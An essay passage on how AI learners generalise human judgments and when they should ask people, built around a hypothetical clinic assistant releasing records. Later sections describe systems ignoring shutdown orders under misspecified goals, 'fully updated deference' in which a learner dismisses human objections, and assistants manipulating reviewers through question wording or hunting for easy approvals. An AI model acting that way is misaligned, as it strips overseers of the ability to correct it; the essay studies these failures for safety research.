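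Models resemble one another more closely. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers with different training labels or underlying networks still made similar judgments. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed the same variant in one family of questions about spatial relations, while the other three variants caused few failures. A second model may therefore miss the same flagrant error as the first.

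Kelly and colleagues also found that people did best on picture questions and worst on mathematics and language questions, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The way the writers selected questions may have exaggerated this contrast.

On text, the evidence is more mixed. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but the strongest model solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models make much the same mix of error types as people do in reasoning tasks, though the models and people could be failing on different problems. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that, in automated marking of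 short answers, the questions on which human markers disagree are not reliably the ones that are hard for language models.

In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 3,968 Japanese quiz questions. It answered 95.0% correctly, compared with 41.6% for people, who could buzz in before the question had finished. Yet when asked to name the portable camping light whose name comes from the Greek for "torch", it often answered "torch", whereas 67% of people correctly said "lantern".

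How hard people find a case is therefore a weak guide to whether a model will fail on it. The clinic might test its assistant on the dead man's genetic results and other agonizing cases and find its verdicts thoughtful, but learn very little about how it would treat a barely conscious patient.

### Buckner on predictive artefacts

When people and a network disagree about an easy case, we naturally assume that the network has blundered. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) draws on Goodman and Quine to question this assumption. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to fool a network. In the best-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people can't see the difference, and the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

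Buckner describes experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 that count against researchers' first suspicion, that such networks had memorized random noise in their training pictures. They altered pictures so that a network misread them, for instance taking a cat for a dog, and then trained new networks on these pictures with the wrong labels. The new networks recognized dogs in ordinary photographs, so the patterns that people couldn't see must carry real information about dogs. Removing such patterns from the training pictures made networks harder to fool, but also less accurate.

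Quine's account gives us some reason to trust the similarities that natural selection equipped us to notice but, as Buckner points out, no reason to think that the ones we miss are unprojectible. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may be vivid to them. An apparent blunder might likewise rest on real structure that people can't perceive.

An *artefact* falls between real structure and noise. It is a pattern that may predict well but comes from the way we observe or process things. A lens flare in a photograph helps us locate the sun, although nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. During that period the aura was a perfect sign of being in the forest, although nothing in the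 forest had that jagged pattern.

The clinic's assistant could also rely on an artefact. Suppose the front-desk scanner leaves a faint grey streak on every form, and only alert patients hand in forms there. The streak then predicts approval, even for new requests, until someone brings a form down from the recovery room and scans it at the front desk.

Buckner suggests three ways to investigate such a pattern: find out what produces it, check whether very different methods also detect it, or intervene on it and see what else changes. Finding the cause would expose the streak at once. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because different networks often make the same mistakes. Intervening shows that adding a streak doesn't make a patient agree, but Buckner recognizes that strictly requiring patterns to pass this test would exclude too much. For example, shaky handwriting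 can be a real sign of sedation, even though neatening the signature wouldn't make the patient less sedated.

Whether hidden structure in the file could make the assistant right depends on the target. If the target is what the staff would approve if asked, the assistant is wrong whenever they say no, whatever patterns the file contains. If the target is reflective approval or goodness, a verdict that looks absurd could be correct, perhaps because the assistant has detected a harm that everyone else missed. But its success in predicting past verdicts wouldn't show this, since an artefact could predict them equally well.

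### Prejudice and unfamiliarity

If a learner in 1860 had confidently upheld a married woman's contract, English judges would have agreed at once that it was wrong. The error would have seemed flagrant because the unjust rule against such contracts was so well entrenched. What seems obvious to people can also depend on what they are used to. Someone who had never heard of organ donation might be horrified to see surgeons remove a dead person's heart.

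Whether an error is flagrant also depends on who judges it. Delphi, whose training data came mainly from educated white Americans, called eating with the left hand in India "normal". Those annotators might not question that answer, but many Indians would immediately recognize it as a mistake.

People may also object more strongly because a machine is involved, so outrage is not a reliable sign that an error is flagrant. César Hidalgo, who ran dozens of experiments with thousands of Americans, reports in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that people judged machines mainly by the harm they caused, but considered intentions when judging humans. They were therefore harsher on machines for accidents. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that reactions to an AI system's moral verdicts depended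 partly on whether people already agreed with them.

Reflection can separate many of these cases. Jiang and colleagues recall that the philosopher John Rawls first proposed looking for patterns in people's moral judgments, and later added principles of justice that could overrule judgments most people shared. We could begin by giving the judges any facts they lack. People who think it wrong to remove the heart will often change their minds when they learn that it will keep another patient alive. Learning more about sedation, however, only strengthens the case against releasing the patient's records.

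We can also change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the reaction stays the same. The release would be just as wrong if the patient were a man, or if a clerk had approved it instead of a machine. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi similarly by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people. Delphi's judgments denied the right in 1.3% of the resulting statements, most often for poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both a prejudice and a conflicting ideal from the same data.

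In 1860 this kind of test would have shown that the verdict depended on marriage, because a widow could make the same contract that a wife could not. The judges could reply that the law treated husband and wife as one person. Changing the details can reveal which feature a verdict depends on, but people still have to decide whether that feature *ought* to matter, and a group with the same upbringing may keep giving the same bad answer even after long reflection. It helps to ask the people who bear the consequences. The sedated patient would object once she woke up. Thousands of women, none of whom could sit as a judge, had petitioned Parliament in 1856 to change the law on married women's property.

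## When a learner should ask a human

Any nurse on the ward would have stopped the clinic's 100 wrongful releases if she had seen those requests. But no nurse has time to read all 10,000, so the assistant needs a *trigger*, a test for which cases to refer to a person.

The assistant can't use a confidence threshold to decide which requests to ask a human about, because it gives every request the same 99% chance of approval. If it asks only when its confidence in its preferred verdict is below 95%, it never asks. Raising the threshold to 99.5% stops the errors, but only because the staff then have to review every request.

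A learner should also ask when rules that fit the record disagree about a case. Suppose the assistant keeps both Rule A (go by free agreement) and Rule S (go by the signed form), and asks whenever their verdicts differ. The rules agree about the 9,900 alert patients and disagree about the 100 sedated ones.

| When the assistant asks | Requests the staff review | Wrongful releases they prevent |
|---|---|---|
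| Confidence is below 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence is below 99.5% | 10,000 | 100 |
| A and S disagree, and the files mention sedation | 100 | 100 |
| A and S disagree, but the files don't mention sedation | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant learns from the answers, it needs to ask only one question. The staff's first refusal eliminates S, and A then gives the right verdict on the other 99 sedated patients. This works only if the assistant is considering both rules and can detect sedation, as the last row shows.

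The two triggers would coincide in a learner that accounted for its uncertainty about rules. If the assistant gave A and S equal weight and averaged their predictions, its probability for a sedated patient would be near 50%, and that low confidence alone would make it ask. Its actual figure of 99% comes from a single rule and ignores the chance that the rule is wrong. A learner that followed Goodman's theory of entrenchment would also ask here, because neither A nor S is better entrenched than the other.

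### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, developed the second trigger into a general framework called KWIK learning. For each case, a KWIK learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", after which it is shown the right answer. It fails if it gives a single inaccurate answer, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases and their order, so it also holds when the mix of cases changes in ways that make calibration unreliable, such as when a firm brings in thousands of forms from sedated patients.

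The simplest method starts with a finite list of rules. If every rule gives the same verdict on a case, the learner returns that verdict. Otherwise it asks, and crosses out the rules that were wrong. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with N rules asks at most N − 1 questions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one regular who always starts a fight, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner can therefore learn to predict every fight after admitting ignorance at most 89 times.

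Some natural rules take many more questions to learn this way. Suppose the clinic records 40 conditions, and release is right only if every condition in some subset holds, but the learner doesn't know which subset. A learner that refuses whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes, all of them wrongful refusals. One that must never make a mistake may have to ask roughly a million questions. The clinic might sensibly prefer the 41 mistakes, since a wrongful refusal usually only delays the patient.

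Reviewers also make mistakes, so one answer can't safely eliminate a rule. To estimate how often people approve one kind of case to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to ask this many times:

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For a margin of five percentage points and 95% reliability, that is 738 questions about a single kind of case.

The guarantee also assumes that the right rule is on the list. Suppose a health office requests a tuberculosis result that the clinic must report by law, but there is no agreement and no form. A learner that considers only A and S will refuse without asking, because both rules lead to refusal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the learner's answers may be inaccurate when the right rule is missing. The learner would discover that its list was incomplete if a human's answer contradicted every remaining rule, but it stops asking once only one rule is left.

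The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) counts this as one of the method's main problems. A learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, so they are unlikely to include the whole truth about the world.

### Choosing which ambiguities to ask about

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a more ambitious goal, *inductive ambiguity identification*. The learner should notice when past judgments don't settle a case, and ask only when it needs to. The paper mentions a classifier in Tom Dietterich's laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Researchers had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the classifier was telling the insects apart by the size of the air bubbles. Ideally, it would have noticed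 that bubble size and insect type always varied together and asked which one mattered.

A Bayesian learner could do this automatically if it had a variable for how much the bubbles matter, because it would become uncertain whenever the answer depended on that variable. Taylor and colleagues say that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible verdicts for each case. Under certain assumptions about how cases arise, the set contains the right verdict about, say, 95% of the time. A set with two verdicts signals an ambiguity. But a method that gave only "approve" for all 10,000 of the clinic's requests would be right 99% of the time, so it would exceed the 95% target without flagging any of the sedated patients. Taylor and colleagues want a system that eventually makes no significant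 mistakes, and a guarantee about averages can't provide that.

Adding more rules to the list creates the opposite problem. In the earlier example with ten features, 16.8 million rules fit all 1,000 verdicts, and they split evenly on every remaining case. A learner that took all of them seriously would ask about everything, including whether New Year matters.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that spends its second week asking about differences in elevation and doesn't ask whether people need brains until its programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that the question about brains matters more, but the system may not.

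So a learner needs an inductive bias to choose its questions as well as its answers. Choosing questions demands less of the bias, because the right rule only has to be among the serious candidates, not ranked first. But a bias can still exclude the right rule. In the language with words only for things a clerk can check, the simplicity prior favoured S over A by nearly 17 million to one, so a learner using that prior would probably drop A from its list before asking anything.

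MIRI states the weaker requirement as a *grain of truth* assumption. For some number k, the learner's starting probability for each rule must be at least 1/k of the probability it should have. The talk reports early results suggesting that a learner can do fairly well and avoid catastrophes under this assumption, at least in some settings. If A should have a probability of 50% but started at 1 in 17 million in the clerk's language, k would be over 8 million, and the assumption would guarantee very little.

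### Guarantees for learners that ask for help

A small risk on each decision can add up to near-certain disaster. If each of 10,000 decisions has a 0.1% chance of doing irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding such harm every time is about 1 in 22,000. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore judge a learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all its decisions. The learner can ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in that case.

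Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This can happen when cases lie along a line divided into many short stretches, and knowing the safe action in one stretch doesn't help predict it in the next. A learner that asks far fewer questions than there are stretches has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are enough wrong guesses to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

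The second theorem is more encouraging. It applies if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows, and that it could learn from ordinary feedback if no mistake were catastrophic. As the number of decisions grows, both the learner's rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor's can then approach zero. The learner keeps track of which policies match the mentor's answers and uses them to propose an action. It takes that action if the mentor has done so in a similar enough case, and otherwise asks.

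This works because of *local generalization*, the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one case is nearly as safe in a very similar case. The learner can still make mistakes, but only close to cases where the mentor chose the same action, so each mistake adds little risk.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to learners whose actions change the situations they face later. They also need the learner to do well, not just avoid disaster. The bound on the share of decisions that need a question shrinks roughly like this, where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case:

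T^(−1/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, that is about 3% of a million decisions with one dimension and 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, reaching 1% would take 10⁴⁴ decisions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that an initial set of data could improve the bounds considerably.

They also assume that the learner can measure perfectly how far a new case is from earlier ones. In their example, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally count as similar, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place them far apart. Likewise, the clinic's learner would have to place two files with identical paperwork far apart if one patient signed under sedation, while treating blue and green ink as nearly the same. The theorem shows that asking is enough for a learner with the right standard of similarity, but it doesn't provide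 that standard.

The guarantee also measures risk only relative to the mentor. If the reviewers mistake signatures for agreement, a learner that copies them perfectly counts as having no extra risk. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

### Armstrong on extending concepts

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has since worked on how a machine might extend the concepts behind its goals. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, introduces the problem as *model splintering*. A concept splinters when features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to those new cases.

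A concept can have one clear successor or several. "Temperature" once covered both how hot things are and how hot they feel, which physics and neuroscience now study separately. The clinic's concept could split too. Suppose a patient agrees to a release on Monday while alert, then signs the form on Tuesday under sedation. "Has agreed" and "agrees now" were either both true or both false in every earlier request, so someone has to decide which one counts.

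Armstrong's group built a small test of this. A learner sees smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It then sees pictures in which the face and the word conflict. It should produce several candidate rules, such as "go by the face" and "go by the word", so that a person can choose.

But there are far more than two candidates. In another test, each image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use any curve of any digit to separate the two kinds of image. Armstrong found that unlabelled images can narrow down the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one, the learner can tell that the top and bottom digits vary separately, while the parts of each digit appear together.

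So the clinic could, with little effort, let the assistant read thousands of requests that nobody has ruled on. If some of their forms come from sedated patients, the assistant can learn that a form doesn't always mean the patient agreed, which it couldn't learn from the 1,000 rulings. It still won't know whether the form or the agreement matters, but it will know to ask a human which one does.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a version of "grue". The record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer nearly every day, so any concept could flip when the record reaches a certain length. For example, someone might want a high bank balance until then and a low one afterwards. Armstrong's answer was to ignore such flips unless there is evidence for them. A person who really planned to stop wanting money would probably leave some trace, such as talk of cashing out. The advice is reasonable, but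 it relies on a prior judgment about which changes are relevant, and Armstrong readily admits that people make such judgments.

Armstrong also suggested combining candidates cautiously instead of always choosing between them. A cautious assistant might release records only when both A and S permit it. This protects the sedated patient but fails the patient who agreed by telephone and signed nothing. Filan pointed out that no compromise is possible between two candidates that are exact opposites.

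In 2026 Armstrong distinguished three ways in which a system can extend its values:

- *naive generalisation*: it applies its current categories to new cases as they stand;
- *guided generalisation*: people watch it and keep correcting it;
- *explicit generalisation*: it has its own robust method of extending concepts, much as people do, so human oversight helps but isn't essential.

On this account, people first notice that a situation doesn't fit, then work out which features matter, and only then weigh them. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the weighing but unreliable at the first two steps. The first step alone would be valuable, since a system that detected a bad fit could stop and ask a human.

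Armstrong's evidence includes a test based on an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong asked Claude 5 Fable, one of Anthropic's models, about a scientist who defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the definition. Claude sided with the second listener. It recognized the story about Plato and suggested that the first listener should have used a plucked bird, but it did not consider that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

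This is a single prompt, and Armstrong concedes that its wording is misleading. Nobody tested it on people for comparison, and many of them would surely also take "fellow" to mean a person. So the test doesn't establish a difference between people and models, but it does illustrate how a true description can hide the one fact that matters. "Patient present, form complete, no objection raised" accurately describes the sedated patient, and a reviewer who saw only those words would probably approve the release.

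Armstrong claims more broadly that guided generalisation won't be enough, because people would keep supplying judgments that the system had failed to reach by itself. Explicit generalisation would avoid this, but so far it is a research goal without a published method. Armstrong also warns that this ability to generalise would make AI systems more capable overall, and so more dangerous if their values were bad. For now, developers have to rely on people for guidance.

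### Why people make good reviewers

People can easily recognize flagrant errors that they would have struggled to anticipate. The clinic's designers might never think of sedation, but a nurse who knows about it can veto the release within a minute. At that speed, a nurse could review the 100 requests on which A and S disagree in under two hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 167 hours.

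Selecting the cases also makes the reviewers more accurate. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a luggage scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A nurse who approves 99 requests in a row may well approve the hundredth without thinking, but one who knows that the assistant found a conflict has a reason to look closely.

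An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the learner, since different models often fail on the same cases. A second system that missed a random tenth of the 100 wrongful releases would let only 10 through, but one that had also learned to go by the form would let through all 100. This is a reason to include human reviewers, though AI reviewers can still help. A model that can recognize when birth dates and postcodes identify patients could have stopped the release of the 50,000 records, which the staff would have allowed.

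Neither kind of reviewer helps if nothing triggers a review, so the clinic could also send some requests to the staff at random. If it sends 300 of the 10,000, there is about a 95% chance that at least one comes from a sedated patient. Random checks need no list of rules, and they work even when the files don't mention sedation, as long as the reviewer can find out whether the patient is sedated. The algorithm from Plaut and colleagues also asks some questions at random. Random checks won't prevent most of the errors, but they can reveal that the errors exist.

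### When asking doesn't help

Carlsmith thinks AI systems will often be able to ask people about hard questions, but describes three situations in which they can't, all concerning whether a highly capable system is manipulating someone. The case may be too complicated to explain, as when the system interacts with a million other programs through an elaborate data structure. There may be no time to ask. Or people's answer may depend so much on how the system words the question that the system effectively chooses the answer.

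Even a clinic runs into the second problem. Suppose an unconscious woman arrives at another hospital at three in the morning, and her doctors need a list of her allergies within minutes. She can't consent, and the reviewers may all be asleep. Refusing until someone answers isn't a safe default, because she could die. The clinic can ask its staff in advance what to do in emergencies, but this works only for the kinds they think of.

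The reviewer's answer also depends on how the question is worded. "There is a signed form on file. May we release the records?" will get a different answer from "She signed while sedated. May we release the records?" Giving the reviewer every detail doesn't solve this, because a long enough list makes the important fact easy to miss. The assistant could word the question in several ways, put it to several people, and treat the matter as open if their answers conflict. That would show some of the ways wording affects the answer, but someone still has to choose the versions.

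Complexity is the most serious of the three in the long run. A person can veto a flagrant error because it is easy to spot quickly. If the system's plans become too complicated for anyone to follow, their errors may be just as bad but harder to spot, and human review loses its main advantage.

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection. Suppose we tell a machine designed to make paperclips to ask us whether a strange object is a paperclip and check whether we say yes. The machine then has to learn the concepts "ask", "us" and "say yes", each of which has its own borderline cases. At the clinic, does it count as asking if the assistant repeats the question five times until a tired reviewer gives in? Does a temporary worker with a staff login count as staff?

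How serious this objection is depends on what the assistant gains from a "yes". If training rewards it for each approved release, it has a reason to look for reviewers who approve easily. If it gains nothing, it has little reason to seek out odd cases of "yes", and an ordinary understanding of the word may be enough. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by never basing the assistant's reward on the answer to its question.

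They can't remove it entirely, because people themselves don't have a precise idea of a free and informed answer. Armstrong gives the example of an AI system that tells a parent, "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain". This puts extreme pressure on the parent, but we would want the system to say it if it were true and the system had done nothing to bring the situation about.

### Deference that ends with confidence

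A learner also needs a reason to accept the answer. The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues published in 2016, offers an elegant one. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether it goes ahead. Let U be the value to the person of the robot's action, with switching off worth 0. If the person knows U and decides sensibly, the robot gains this much by waiting:

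E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The gain is never negative, so a robot designed to pursue what the person wants has no reason to avoid the person's veto. But if the robot is certain about U, the gain is zero.

Suppose a proper release is worth 1 to the clinic's patients, a wrongful one −20, and a refusal 0. The last column is for a reviewer who stops every wrongful release but also blocks 5% of the proper ones.

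| Assistant's probability that the release is proper | Release at once | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask a fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

When the assistant is 99% confident, asking even the fallible reviewer is worthwhile if the penalty for each question is less than about 0.15. A fixed threshold such as 95% is arbitrary because the right one depends on the stakes. At 99.9%, however, the assistant expects to do better by ignoring the reviewer. Even without being certain, it stops deferring because it expects the reviewer's mistakes to do more harm than its own.

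That would be fine if its confidence were justified. But in 2017 Ryan Carey showed that when designers make an error in the set of goals such a system considers possible, it can ignore an order to shut down, because none of those goals gives it a reason to obey. A clinic assistant that considers only Rule S would likewise assume the release was good and treat a nurse's veto as a mistake.

Carey concluded that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have checked, rather than on the whole theory of what people might want. At the clinic, that module could be a lock on the records that only the staff can open. As long as the assistant couldn't get around the lock, its opinion of the nurse's judgment would make no difference.

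Yudkowsky calls the general problem *fully updated deference*. A learner that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people. By then it no longer needs them, provided its way of learning was sound. But if its designers made a mistake, such as aiming it at recorded approval when they wanted reflective approval, more evidence will only make it more certain of the wrong target. People's objections won't correct it, because it will already have an explanation for them.

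Armstrong describes the same endpoint more optimistically in the AXRP interview. A learner that knew people's true values could tell when their feedback was reliable, because reliable feedback would be exactly the feedback that pointed towards those values. He adds that we wouldn't want a learner to think this way from the beginning. A learner with false beliefs about our values would judge our feedback in the same way, and could overrule it with the same confidence.

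### Labelling, vetoing and revising

People can do three jobs for a learner. They *label* a case by giving a verdict that the learner can use later. They *veto* an action by stopping it before it happens. They *revise* when they change the concept itself, for instance by deciding that agreement requires being awake and adding a box for sedation to every file.

| What goes wrong | Labelling | Vetoing | Revising |
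|---|---|---|---|
| The record has no cases of this kind | helps if a trigger or random check selects one | stops the error if a reviewer sees it | can help |
| The files leave out a fact that matters | helps little, since the learner can't use the fact | works if the reviewer knows the fact | can add it |
| The harm takes months to appear | fails | fails | can prevent a repeat |
| Most reviewers make the same mistake | repeats the mistake | repeats the mistake | works only if someone challenges them |

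In most current training, people label cases. Labelling can separate A from S only if someone labels a case where they conflict. If the files leave out sedation, a hundred refusals will look like random noise to the learner, and it may become slightly less confident about everyone. Multicalibration can't correct this either.

A veto protects the patient even when the learner understands nothing, but like any verdict without a reason, it teaches the learner little. If a human vetoes a form scanned in the recovery room, the learner might conclude that the patient wasn't in a state to agree, or that the clinic distrusts that scanner.

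Revising takes longer, but it is the only one of the three that can correct a shared mistake. Armstrong's favourite example is the American Declaration of Independence, whose writers said that "all men are created equal" without meaning that women should vote. Later generations argued from that sentence that women should vote, but it took people excluded by the old reading to insist on the better one. A learner would not have learned this from labels made in 1776, and the officials of the time would have vetoed it.

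A revision also changes what the old verdicts are evidence of. If the clinic decides that a yes obtained through skilful persuasion isn't free agreement, some of its earlier releases become mistakes. The clinic has to mark these for the learner, which it can do accurately only if staff recorded their reasons.
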